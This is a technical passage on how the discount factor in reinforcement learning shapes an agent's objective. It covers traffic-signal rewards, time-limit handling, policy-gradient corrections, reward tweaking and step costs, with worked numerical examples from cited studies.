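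$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i = \sum_{i=1}^{M} (M-i+1)\,c_i$$

The factor M − i + 1 gives more weight to earlier completions. Without it, the sum is the final number of completed trips. Over all 60 steps, the cumulative counts add up to 555 for policy A and 10 for policy B, but the completions in each interval add up to 10 for both, so Hu and Ma's replacement removes the information that distinguishes a fast policy from a slow one.

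Their last step is to maximise the completions in each interval separately. They acknowledge that this greedy approach may not minimise travel time. A controller that considered only the current interval would have no reason to hold vehicles at the boundary so that traffic moves faster later. The trained agents aren't greedy, because at γ = 0.99 they also value future completions. Discounting restores some preference for early completions, but the weights still differ from those in the correct sum.

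The error doesn't undermine the measured results, because Hu and Ma also report travel times directly. They tested their method on a small network with a 3-kilometre motorway, four ramps and four urban areas. During a three-hour peak, 47,271 vehicles set out. The table shows the average travel time per vehicle.

| Control | Average travel time in seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,784 | |
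| Boundaries only | 3,186 | −16% |
| Ramps only | 2,824 | −25% |
| Both | 2,599 | −31% |

These averages come from five training runs for each type of control. The agents did well partly because they first learned to imitate conventional controllers and then to improve on them. Without this imitation, the average with both types of control was 2,892 seconds.

Hu and Ma's results don't show that completions are a good substitute for travel time. The "reward" they list for each method equals, to within rounding, the number of seconds saved per vehicle compared with no control, so it can't be the number of completed trips.

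### Discounting favours unequal waits

Suppose that two trips start together and a controller can make them finish at steps 1 and 11 or both at step 5. The average completion time is 6 steps for the first plan and 5 for the second, so the second has the shorter total time. At γ = 0.9, however, the first plan has the higher return:

$$1 + 0.9^{10} = 1.349 \quad\text{against}\quad 2 \times 0.9^4 = 1.312$$

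At γ = 0.99 the returns are 1.904 and 1.921, so the order reverses. The threshold is about 0.921.

This happens because the weight γ^(t−1) is a convex function of time, which means that it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If two trips would both finish at step t, making one finish k steps earlier and the other k steps later leaves the average unchanged. But the return rises by

$$\gamma^{t-1}\left(\gamma^{-k/2} - \gamma^{k/2}\right)^2$$

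A square can't be negative, so spreading out the completion times raises the return at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

The example combines this gain with the loss from a longer average travel time. At γ = 0.9, moving both trips from step 5 to step 6 lowers the return by 0.131. Spreading them from step 6 to steps 1 and 11 then raises it by 0.168, so the return rises overall. At γ = 0.99, the delay lowers the return by 0.019 and the spread raises it by only 0.002.

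The gain can also be expressed in time. At γ = 0.9, finishing one trip at step 1 and another at step 11 gives the same return as finishing both at step 4.7, although the average is 6. At γ = 0.99, the equivalent is step 5.9. For γ close to one, spreading out the completion times raises the return about as much as reducing their average by (1−γ)/2 times their variance. If completion times have a standard deviation of 10 steps, their variance is 100, so at γ = 0.99 the spread raises the return about as much as finishing every trip half a step earlier. This is why the split plan in the previous section could beat the even plan, although its completion times added up to more.

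Total time depends only on the sum of the waits, so two waits of 6 minutes count the same as one of 1 minute and one of 11. Discounting completions mildly favours unequal waits, an effect that an engineer who switches from total time probably doesn't intend.

Economists study the same mathematics in time lotteries, where a person is certain to receive a prize but the date is random. Suppose a trip finishes at step 1 or step 11 with equal probability. At γ = 0.9 its expected discounted value is 0.674, while finishing at step 6 for certain is worth 0.590. Anyone who maximises expected discounted value at a constant rate prefers the lottery to a certain date equal to its average. No single γ between 0 and 1 can represent the preferences of travellers who would rather know when they will arrive. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises expected return, so it will accept unpredictable journeys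 for the same reason that it accepts unequal ones.

Discounting also gives less weight to travellers who set out later. The weight of a completion depends on the time since the episode began, not on how long the traveller has been on the road. Delaying a later traveller by a minute therefore reduces the return by less than delaying an earlier one, even though both delays add a minute to total travel time.

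### Seconds or decisions

The time between a controller's decisions can vary. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, study an agent that controls a single intersection by choosing which lanes have a green light. Its next decision comes one second later if it keeps the current lights, but six seconds later if it changes them, because the signals first go through three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in all directions.

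Discounting once per decision overvalues the longer action. Suppose that after a change, one vehicle passes in the first second and two in the sixth. Most earlier controllers would count this as a reward of 3 and discount later rewards by γ. Yan and colleagues instead discount each second, which gives a reward of 1 + 2γ^5 and discounts later rewards by γ^6. At γ = 0.99, the reward is 2.90 and the factor for later rewards is 0.94 instead of 0.99.

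The difference grows each time the agent changes the lights. In one minute, an agent that never changes the lights makes 60 decisions, and one that changes them at every decision makes 10. Discounting per decision at γ = 0.99 gives a vehicle released after that minute a weight of 0.55 for the first agent and 0.90 for the second. An agent can therefore raise its return by changing the lights more often, even if it doesn't release any vehicle sooner. With discounting per second, two episodes that release the same number of vehicles in every second have the same return.

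When Yan and colleagues trained agents with both methods, the two agents that discounted per decision struggled to learn a successful policy in both light and heavy traffic, while those that discounted per second learned much better policies. Each version had only three training runs, but the results suggest that discounting per second helped the agents learn as well as correcting the objective. The district controllers avoid this problem because their decisions are evenly spaced in time.

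### Rewarding long waits

Counting every vehicle equally can leave someone stuck at a red light. Yan and colleagues consider a main road with an endless queue and a single car waiting to cross it. Serving the car interrupts the main road for 11 seconds, including the signal changes before and after. If the main road releases a vehicle every two seconds and γ is 0.99 per second, keeping its light green forever gives a return of 50.3, while serving the car gives at most 46.9 by Yan and colleagues' formula. The time the car has already waited doesn't affect either number, so it never gets a green light. Minimising total travel time wouldn't help the car either, because each interruption delays everyone in the queue.

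To prevent this, Yan and colleagues make the reward for releasing a vehicle grow with its travel time. The reward for a vehicle that has taken τ seconds is τ^η, where η is an adjustable equity factor. At η = 0, every vehicle counts as 1. At η = 1, a car that has taken five minutes counts as much as 27 cars that have each taken 11 seconds, which is about the minimum in their simulation. At η = 0.25, the five-minute car counts as much as 2.3 of the 11-second cars.

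This reward creates a new problem, because the agent may earn more by making a vehicle wait longer. Releasing a lone vehicle now earns τ^η, and releasing it one second later earns γ(τ+1)^η. Holding it for another second pays if

$$\gamma\left(1+\frac{1}{\tau}\right)^{\eta} > 1$$

The reward grows fastest in percentage terms just after the vehicle arrives, so the incentive to hold the vehicle is strongest then. Waiting another second raises the return as long as the travel time is below the threshold in the table.

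| Equity factor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 seconds | 24 seconds | 249 seconds |
| 0.5 | 4 seconds | 49 seconds | 499 seconds |
| 1 | 9 seconds | 99 seconds | 999 seconds |

Holding a lone vehicle increases its discounted reward until roughly η/(1−γ) seconds. At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, releasing it after 11 seconds earns 11, while holding it until 99 seconds earns 40.9, discounted back to the 11-second mark. The gain is much smaller at η = 0.25, where releasing it after 11 seconds earns 1.82 and holding it until 25 seconds earns 1.94 on the same basis.

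Here a discount factor closer to one strengthens the incentive to hold a vehicle back. Without discounting, the reward for the vehicle grows as long as it waits, so the agent earns the most by holding it until just before the episode ends. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on η from the condition for releasing a vehicle promptly. For a vehicle that has taken 11 seconds, that limit is about 0.12 at γ = 0.99. With η = 0.25, γ has to be below about 0.978 to remove the incentive to hold it.

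The condition applies to a lone vehicle. In real traffic, holding one vehicle may also delay or help others, so an incentive to hold a lone vehicle doesn't mean the trained agent will hold every vehicle. In the experiments, η = 0 worked better than η = 1 in light traffic, and η = 1 worked better in heavy traffic. Yan and colleagues explain that long waits on side roads become a problem mainly when the intersection is crowded. The incentive to hold vehicles might also have contributed to the poor result for η = 1 in light traffic, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

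An equity factor of 0.25 gave the best results across all levels of traffic. In simulated tests with 3,500 to 4,500 vehicles arriving per hour, the agent released 92.9 percent of them within the hour. The best conventional method, which was tuned separately for each test, released 88.8 percent. On a full day of traffic from an intersection in Freiburg, the agent reduced average travel time by nearly 30 percent. That average covers every trip, because there was so little traffic at night that every method released all the vehicles by the end of the day.

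Average travel time can be misleading if it leaves out unfinished trips. Yan and colleagues observed that some poorly trained agents kept the same light green all the time. The vehicles that got through had short travel times, while the others waited indefinitely. The researchers therefore tracked progress during training by measuring the waiting times of vehicles still at the intersection when the episode ended.

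Some designers want waits to be unequal. Vlachogiannis and colleagues base their reward on the number of people on each road instead of the number of vehicles, so a full bus gets a green light sooner than a car with only a driver. They report that delays and queues per person fell by 15 to more than 55 percent compared with controllers that count vehicles. Their reward explicitly favours fuller vehicles, and the operator can adjust how strongly.

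## Does the training algorithm optimise the objective its discount factor describes?

The training algorithm often optimises the discounted objective only approximately. The returns in the previous sections describe the stated objective, but the updates that train the policy may follow a different quantity, and researchers may report a third as the score. Zhou and Gayah, for example, trained traffic controllers on discounted completions but judged them by undiscounted completions and total travel time.

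The updates can depart from the written objective because of how the program handles time limits or because it omits a factor that the mathematics requires. Researchers may also choose γ to make learning easier, without wanting the agent to prefer early rewards.

### What happens at the time limit

Many algorithms learn an estimate of each state's value, v̂, and improve it one step at a time. If an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards the target

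$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Researchers call this bootstrapping because the algorithm builds one estimate from another. If the task has ended, no reward can follow, so the target is just r.

When a time limit stops the episode, the programmer has to choose between these targets. Using r alone makes the limit part of the task, while using r + γv̂(s′) treats it as an interruption. Pardo and colleagues used the second target to train their robot to keep hopping.

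With completion rewards, this choice determines whether the agent has a deadline. Suppose the traffic example has a third policy, C, which would complete all ten trips at step 90 if the simulation kept running. Every training episode still stops at step 60. The table shows the value of each policy from the start of the episode, assuming the estimates are accurate.

| Policy | Trips finish at | γ = 1, limit ends the task | γ = 1, value estimated beyond the limit | γ = 0.99, limit ends the task | γ = 0.99, value estimated beyond the limit |
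|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steps 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| B | Step 60 | 10 | 10 | 5.53 | 5.53 |
| C | Step 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.09 |

If the limit ends the task, an undiscounted agent has no reason to finish early, but it must finish by step 60. If the algorithm instead estimates the value beyond the limit, the agent has no reason to meet that deadline or leave a safety margin before it. Policy C earns nothing during the episode, but at step 60 the algorithm credits it with the ten trips it will complete later. At γ = 1, those trips count in full however late they finish, so the agent maximises the expected number of trips it ever completes.

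An undiscounted agent may never even have to finish. Without a real ending to provide a target of zero, an estimate that starts too high can stay too high, as with the earlier agent that stays put instead of taking a gamble.

When a time limit exists only for training, the algorithm should estimate the value of the steps that would follow it. In one of the tasks from Pardo and colleagues, the agent moves a ball and earns +1 each time the ball pushes a cube onto a target, which then moves elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the agent that estimated the value beyond the limit reached far more targets than one that treated every cut-off as the end of the task.

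The opposite mismatch also occurs. Tessler and Mannor point out that the original code for TD3, a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots, doesn't treat time-outs as endings, although its developers score the robots on total reward over 1,000 steps. Training therefore leaves out a deadline that affects the score. This works well on the standard robot tasks, but Tessler and Mannor doubt it would work in general.

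### Why the agent has to observe the time left

In the Queue of Cars task from Pardo and colleagues, as in the basketball example, the best action depends on the time left. A driver is stuck behind slow traffic, nine places from an exit, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash that ends the episode.

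Suppose the driver is one place from the exit, and the car stays where it is if an attempt to overtake fails without a crash. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.80 and staying with 0.50. With two steps left, staying is slightly better, at 0.90 against 0.88, because the driver can still overtake at the last step. The best action therefore depends on how many steps are left, even when the car is in the same place.

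An agent that can't observe the time has to follow the same rule in both situations. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. When the agent received the remaining time as an input, it learned to adjust its risk-taking to how much time was left. Without that input, it settled on worse strategies, which varied between training runs.

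The missing input also makes the learning targets inconsistent. The same position sometimes has the target r, because time has run out, and sometimes r + γv̂(s′). The algorithm learns a kind of average of the two, which may be wrong in both cases.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and an episode lasts three steps. The rewards and the discount factor of 0.99 were the same for three agents:

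- The agent that observed the time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed put.
- The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time and was paying for useless moves.
- The agent that estimated the value beyond the limit always headed for the larger reward.

A lower discount factor can hide the problem. On standard robot tasks, PPO without a clock often kept up with the time-aware version for a while at γ = 0.99 but often failed badly at γ = 1. Discounting shrinks the future rewards the agent can't predict, so the contradictions between targets are smaller. A designer whose agent fails at γ = 1 should therefore check whether it can observe the time before blaming the undiscounted objective.

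### The factor that most policy-gradient software leaves out

PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇. The parameters affect the probability of an episode only through the probabilities π(A_t | S_t) of the actions that the agent takes. The gradient is therefore

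$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[G\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid S_t)\Bigr]$$

An action at step t can't change the rewards that came before it, and their contributions to this expression average out to zero. Only the rewards from step t onwards remain. In the return, those rewards have the weights γ^(t−1), γ^t and so on, so they add up to γ^(t−1)G_t, where G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + … is the return with discounting restarted at step t. This gives

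$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid S_t)\Bigr]$$

The factor γ^(t−1), or γ^t if steps are counted from zero, reduces the influence of late decisions. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.55 for a decision at step 60 and 0.05 at step 300. The usual update keeps the discounting inside G_t but drops this outer factor, so every decision has full influence.

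Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software collection. None of them explicitly applied the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms drew attention to this. Two of the papers contained incorrect claims about the gradient.

Dropping the factor changes how the preference for speed varies over an episode. Suppose a robot is ten steps from the exit and wastes one step. If discounting restarts at the current step, the loss is 0.0091, and the usual update uses this figure whether the robot is at step 1 or step 300. The exact gradient reduces it to 0.00045 at step 300. An agent trained with the usual update therefore has as much incentive to hurry late in the episode as at the start.

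### An update that follows no objective

Nota and Thomas prove that the usual update may not maximise any objective. In their example, the agent continues with probability p at its first decision and otherwise stops and earns nothing. If it continues, it succeeds with probability q at its second decision and earns 1. The expected return is γpq with discounting and pq without.

The exact discounted gradient has a slope of γq in the direction of p and γp in the direction of q. The usual update has slopes of γq and p, because it drops the factor γ from the second decision. If these were the slopes of some function, following them around a closed loop would lead back to the function's starting value. Suppose that p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, then q does the same, and then p and q fall back in turn. The total change is

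$$0.08\gamma + 0.72 - 0.72\gamma - 0.08 = 0.64\,(1-\gamma)$$

This is positive whenever γ is below one, so no function has these slopes. Nota and Thomas prove the same result by comparing second derivatives.

The update is harmless in this example because it always increases p and q, as it should. In their other example, which has a worse outcome, the agent makes two decisions, but a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action a₁ over a₂ at both. At the first, a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns −1. At the second, a₁ earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while a₂ earns 2 and leads to a penalty of 100.

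With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the discounted objective favours a₁. The undiscounted objective also favours a₁, by 99 to −99. But the usual update credits each decision with its immediate reward and gives both decisions full weight. The first decision pushes p up with a strength of 2 and the second pushes it down with a strength of 4, so the agent learns to always choose a₂, which is the worst policy under both objectives.

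A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas state that similar examples exist at 0.99 when episodes are long. The conflict arises because the two decisions share a parameter. Neural networks routinely share parameters between states, although they can usually learn to treat different states differently.

An October 2026 revision of the paper describes two limits on the result. In particular tasks, such as those with only one step, the usual update can be the gradient of some function. The proof also doesn't cover the complete update of every algorithm. PPO, for instance, improves a temporary objective that it calculates from a fixed batch of data, and that objective has a gradient.

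Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gives a more favourable account, in which the usual update approximates the undiscounted gradient. The undiscounted total can be written in terms of discounted returns:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_t = G_1 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=2}^{H} G_t$$

Changing the policy affects both the returns from the states the agent visits and which states it visits. The usual update accounts only for the first effect. Nota shows that the error from ignoring the second is at most a constant times 1−γ. In the two-decision example, the undiscounted slope in the direction of p is q, while the usual update gives γq, so the error is (1−γ)q.

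Nota also proves that training converges for the undiscounted objective if the updates gradually shrink and γ rises towards one quickly enough. Convergence here means reaching a policy that, to a first approximation, no small change would improve. This may not be the best policy. Most training runs keep γ fixed, so the error never disappears. The constant can also be very large, because it grows with the number of states and the length of the episode.

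For completion rewards, this error can be the only source of a preference for speed. If every policy the agent might adopt completes all ten trips, the undiscounted gradient is zero. The usual update then consists entirely of Nota's error term, which pushes the agent towards finishing sooner.

### Does the missing factor matter in practice?

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether restoring the factor helps. In an actor-critic algorithm, an actor selects actions and a critic estimates values. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with a version that included the missing factor in the actor's updates. They scored both versions on discounted return in twelve tasks, which paired each of two simulated robots with six discount factors.

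Ordinary PPO did better than the corrected version in eight of the twelve tasks, even though the corrected version follows the gradient of the score. The researchers suspected that late experience, which the corrected version almost ignores, was helping the neural network learn useful features. So they built another version that used the extra late signal only to train the network's shared layers, not to choose actions directly. It beat the corrected version in all eight of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

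They then made late experience misleading by reversing the sign of every reward after a certain step, which at γ = 0.99 is about step 300. Rewards that late have little weight in the discounted score. Ordinary PPO still learned from them at full weight, and it performed much worse than the corrected version in ten of the twelve tasks.

Dropping the factor therefore seems to help when the late part of an episode resembles the early part, as when a robot walks steadily. It may be riskier in a traffic simulation where the roads fill up and then empty, though the experiments didn't include such a task.

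The missing factor doesn't always change the final policy. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Laroche and Tachet (2021) that the usual update can reach the discounted optimum if the algorithm stores a separate policy for each state and knows the true values. This makes sense because a policy that is optimal from every state doesn't need to do worse from one state to do better from another.

### A lower discount factor can make learning easier

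Researchers who care only about the undiscounted total still often train with γ below one, because distant rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose an action adds 1 unit to the next reward, and each of the episode's 60 rewards also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, the agent needs about 480 trials of each action before the difference between the average returns is twice its standard error. At γ = 0.9, it needs about 42, because discounting removes most of the noise from later steps.

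This benefit depends on the effect arriving early. If the action instead adds 1 unit to the reward at step 40, discounting at 0.9 reduces the effect to 0.016, and the agent needs about 156,000 trials. Without discounting, it still needs 480.

Zhang and colleagues studied this use of discounting with six simulated robots, scoring them on undiscounted return. They varied only the critic's discount factor, from 0.95 to 1, and averaged 30 runs for each setting. The best value was always below 1. Setting γ = 1 usually made performance worse, even though the critic was then estimating the same undiscounted return used for scoring.

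Noise explained only part of this. When the researchers gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should have reduced the noise, performance at γ = 1 fell significantly in four of the six tasks. At γ = 0.99, the extra samples did little harm. The researchers conclude that long-range values are also harder for a neural network to represent, so the critic makes worse predictions for situations it hasn't trained on.

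Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe the same trade-off for an agent that plans with an estimated model of its environment. They divide the agent's loss into bias and variance. Bias is what the agent would lose by planning with a low γ even if its model were perfect, and variance is the further loss from errors in the model. Above the Blackwell discount factor the bias is zero, so raising γ further can only add variance.

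Lefebvre and Durand build on earlier limits for these losses from Jiang and colleagues (2015) and Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020). The title of the 2020 paper calls the discount factor a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting noise. With more data, the model improves and the variance shrinks, so a γ that suited a small dataset may be too low for a large one.

Poor observations can also favour a lower γ. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent couldn't tell them apart. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as more states were merged. When the agent couldn't distinguish any states, γ = 0 was enough. An agent that can't recognise its situation can do little to prepare for later rewards, so it loses less by ignoring them.

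In a separate test, the researchers trained PPO on the pole-balancing task in episodes of up to 500 steps, with five discount factors between 0 and 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, γ = 0.98 gave the best results. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no setting worked. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only ten agents per combination and took the other training settings from a recommended configuration with γ = 0.98.

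### Training with discounting for an undiscounted goal

If low discount factors are easier to train with but give the wrong objective, a designer could change the rewards to compensate. Tessler and Mannor call this reward tweaking. The agent learns from a substitute reward with discounting, and a second learning program adjusts that reward so that the agent does well on the undiscounted total of the original rewards.

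A suitable substitute always exists when γ is above zero, because dividing the reward at step t by γ^(t−1) cancels the discounting exactly. In the traffic example at γ = 0.9, a trip completed at step 60 would earn about 501 instead of 1. But such large late rewards bring back the noise that discounting was meant to reduce. Another substitute adds to each reward the part of the expected future reward that discounting would remove. This gives the agent credit sooner, but calculating the substitute requires knowing the optimal values in advance.

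Tessler and Mannor therefore learn the substitute reward from experience. Their program stores episodes and compares pairs of segments from them. If one segment has a higher undiscounted total under the original reward, the program adjusts the substitute to give that segment the higher discounted return. The agent trains on the current substitute while the program keeps improving it. In the puddle example from an earlier section, even an agent with γ = 0 takes the shortest route when trained on the right substitute.

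The main test used Hopper, the one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Tessler and Mannor compared TD3 with and without reward tweaking, using five training runs for each discount factor. Both versions observed the time left in the episode. The table shows the average undiscounted score.

| γ | Planning range in steps | Ordinary reward | Reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
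| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | Whole episode | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With the ordinary reward, the agent trained at γ = 1 scored less than half as much as the one trained at 0.99, even though only the γ = 1 agent was trained to maximise the quantity the researchers measured. A missing clock can't explain this failure. Tessler and Mannor attribute it to unstable learning, which reward tweaking doesn't fix.

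The method helps most when γ is too low. At γ = 0.97, it more than tripled the score. At 0.99, the best setting for both versions, the gain was about 7 percent. That gain may not be real, given the standard deviations of 246 and 141 and the small number of runs. The method needs no extra experience from the environment, but it does need much more computation, so it makes most sense when something prevents the designer from using a higher γ.

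The robot earns rewards throughout the episode, so these results may not carry over to completion rewards. Even if reward tweaking worked perfectly on the traffic example, it would make the agent indifferent to speed at every discount factor, because the substitute is meant to reproduce the undiscounted ranking, in which policies A and B tie.

### What γ says about an agent's aim

A configuration file with γ = 0.99 shows how quickly credit for a reward fades as the algorithm passes it back to earlier decisions. If rewards arrive at completion and nothing rescales them, training will usually favour the faster of two equally reliable ways to finish. The file doesn't show whether the designer wanted this preference for speed or whether γ is artificial in Dewanto and Gallagher's sense.

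γ = 1 is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have a strict deadline or none, depending on one line of code that handles time-outs. To work out the objective, a reader also needs to know when the rewards arrive, whether the program changes them before training, and whether the agent observes the time left.

All of this describes only what training encourages. The trained agent may fall short of the optimum, as the Hopper results show, so the designer has to test its behaviour. The designer can offer it a choice between a thorough plan and a quick one that yields a fifth fewer completions, and vary how many steps the quick plan saves. An agent that maximised discounted return at γ = 0.99 would take the quick plan if it saved at least 23 steps. If the trained agent switches to the quick plan only when it saves about 60 steps, its choices in this test correspond to a γ of about 0.996. An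 agent that always takes the quick plan may never have learned to carry out the thorough one, so the designer should also test it with the quick plan unavailable.

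## How can a designer say how much speed is worth?

A designer has to decide what the agent should do when completing more tasks conflicts with completing them sooner. The table lists four common intentions and an objective that matches each.

| Intention | Objective | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Complete as many tasks as possible by a deadline | Completion reward, γ = 1 | Speed before the deadline |
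| Do the same, but break ties by speed | Completion reward with γ above the critical value, or a two-stage rule | Time savings that cost completions |
| Minimise total time | Cost of 1 per unfinished trip per step, γ = 1 | Whether a late trip ever finishes |
| Maximise completions per hour | Average reward per step | One-off delays |

As the previous section showed, a completion reward at γ = 1 sets a deadline only if the time limit ends the task.

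To break ties by speed, the designer can use a discount factor above the critical value, if they can find that value. A two-stage rule avoids the search by finding the highest expected number of completions, then choosing the policy with the least total time among those that achieve it. This rule is called lexicographic because, as in alphabetical order, the second criterion matters only when the first is tied. Applied strictly, it would delay every trip until just before the deadline if that added a one-in-a-million chance of one more completion. Few designers want that, so a designer might let the second stage give up a small share of completions, such as 0.1 percent, to save time.

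### Putting a price on delay

To minimise total trip time, the designer can give a reward of −1 at every step for each unfinished trip. The undiscounted return is then the negative of the total trip time.

This cost adds no extra penalty for a trip that never finishes. In an earlier example, the quick plan completed eight trips at step 10 and abandoned two, while the thorough plan completed all ten at step 40. Over 60 steps, the quick plan's total is 200, with 80 from the finished trips and 120 from the abandoned ones. The thorough plan's total is 400. An agent that minimises total time therefore abandons the two trips, as the discounted agent did at γ = 0.99. The thorough plan would have the lower total only if the episode lasted more than 160 steps.

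The designer can state the trade directly by combining a completion reward of 1 with a cost c per unfinished trip per step:

$$G = N_H - c \times \text{(total time)}$$

One completion is then worth 1/c steps of travel time. The thorough plan returns 10 − 400c and the quick plan 8 − 200c, so the agent completes all ten trips if c is below 0.01. If each step is one minute and c = 0.01, one more completion justifies up to 100 extra minutes of travel, summed over all travellers. This trade-off stays the same throughout the episode, unlike the one that discounting implies.

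*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests using money as the common unit for everything a driverless car must weigh. Even safety can be priced this way, as the US Department of Transportation did when it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A traffic engineer could similarly put a price on a minute of a traveller's time and on a failed trip.

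### Completions per hour

Average reward, also called the gain, is the total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps grows without limit. In an episode of fixed length H, dividing by H doesn't change which policy is best, so maximising completions per hour is the same as maximising completions at γ = 1. The two objectives differ when the agent can start new work as soon as it finishes the old.

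Suppose a delivery robot works indefinitely. It can stay in a quiet district, where it delivers a parcel every 5 minutes, or spend 30 minutes moving to a busy one, where it delivers a parcel every 4 minutes. The long-run rates are 12 and 15 parcels per hour, so moving has the higher average reward. If the designer instead discounts each minute by γ = 0.99, staying is worth 19.6 and moving 18.2, so the robot stays. It moves only if γ is above about 0.9925.

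Dewanto and Gallagher describe how the two criteria are related when γ is close to one. The discounted value is approximately

$$V_\gamma \approx \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h$$

Here g is the average reward, and h, the bias, measures the lasting effect of where the agent starts and what it does before it reaches its long-run rate. As γ approaches one, the difference in g between two policies eventually outweighs any difference in h, much as completions outweigh time in a task that ends.

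Average reward has its own degeneracy, because a finite delay doesn't change an average over infinite time. A robot that wanders for 10,000 minutes before moving to the busy district has the same average as one that moves at once. The designer can break this tie by choosing the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest average. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this approach to a family of criteria that Veinott published in 1969. Each criterion breaks ties left by the one before, and the last is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

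Maximising a rate can also lead the agent to abandon difficult tasks. Suppose a new batch of ten trips arrives whenever the controller finishes the previous batch or gives up on it. If each step lasts one minute, the quick plan completes eight trips every 10 minutes, or 48 per hour, and the thorough plan completes ten every 40 minutes, or 15 per hour. The quick plan may suit a taxi firm with an endless supply of similar customers, but not a hospital whose patients all need treatment.

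### Step costs can reward failing fast

Designers often encourage speed in a single-goal task with a step cost, which applies until the episode ends. Let p be the probability of success, L the average length of successful episodes and L_fail the average length of failed ones. With a reward of 1 for success and a cost of c per step, the expected undiscounted return is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = p - c\,p\,L - c\,(1-p)\,L_{\text{fail}}$$

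If c equals 1−γ and γ is close to one, the first two terms nearly match the discounted return. The last term has no counterpart in the discounted return, because discounting doesn't penalise the length of failed episodes. Ayoub and colleagues write that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting. That is a good approximation when success is almost certain, but the step penalty and discounting can rank policies differently when some episodes fail.

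Penalising the length of failed attempts can be useful. Suppose two language models are both right 80 percent of the time and use 500 tokens on average when they are right. When they are wrong, one uses 500 tokens and the other 5,000. Discounting the correctness reward gives them nearly the same return, while a penalty of 0.0001 per token puts the model with shorter wrong answers ahead by 0.09. A company that pays for every token would want that model to score higher.

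The same per-step penalty can make failure the best available outcome. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, the goal is 30 steps away and reaching it gives a reward of 10. An agent that finishes has a return of −20, while one that crashes at step 2 has a return of −2. A discounted completion reward without a step penalty avoids this problem.

A crash penalty above 18 would make finishing better in this example, but the required penalty depends on the distance. If the goal were 100 steps away, the penalty would have to be above 98. A more general solution is to subtract 1 from a failed episode's return for each step that remains before the horizon. With a horizon of 60, a crash at step 2 then has a return of −60, well below the −20 for finishing.

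Sometimes the designer does want the agent to give up. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, an attempt that takes 30 steps has a total penalty of 3, so with a reward of 10 it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. This rule might be sensible for a robot searching for a lost parcel, as long as the designer chose the 30 percent threshold deliberately.

### A constant can become a step cost

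A designer can accidentally create a step cost by subtracting the same number from every reward. This seems harmless, and the Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* asks students to prove that adding a constant C to every reward doesn't affect the relative values of states in an episode of a given length. Without discounting, every return from the start of an H-step episode changes by C times H. In a discounted task that never ends, every value changes by C/(1−γ).

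The proof depends on the fixed length. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox states more generally that adding a constant to the reward preserves the optimal policies if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. He notes that typical tasks with goal or failure states don't meet this condition.

The table shows the undiscounted returns for a robot that earns 1 for delivering a parcel, with a horizon of 60 steps.

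| Constant added to every reward | How the episode ends | Deliver at step 10 | Deliver at step 60 | Crash at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | At step 60 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| +0.1 | At step 60 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| −0.1 | At delivery or crash | 0.0 | −5.0 | −0.2 |
| +0.1 | At delivery or crash | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.2 |

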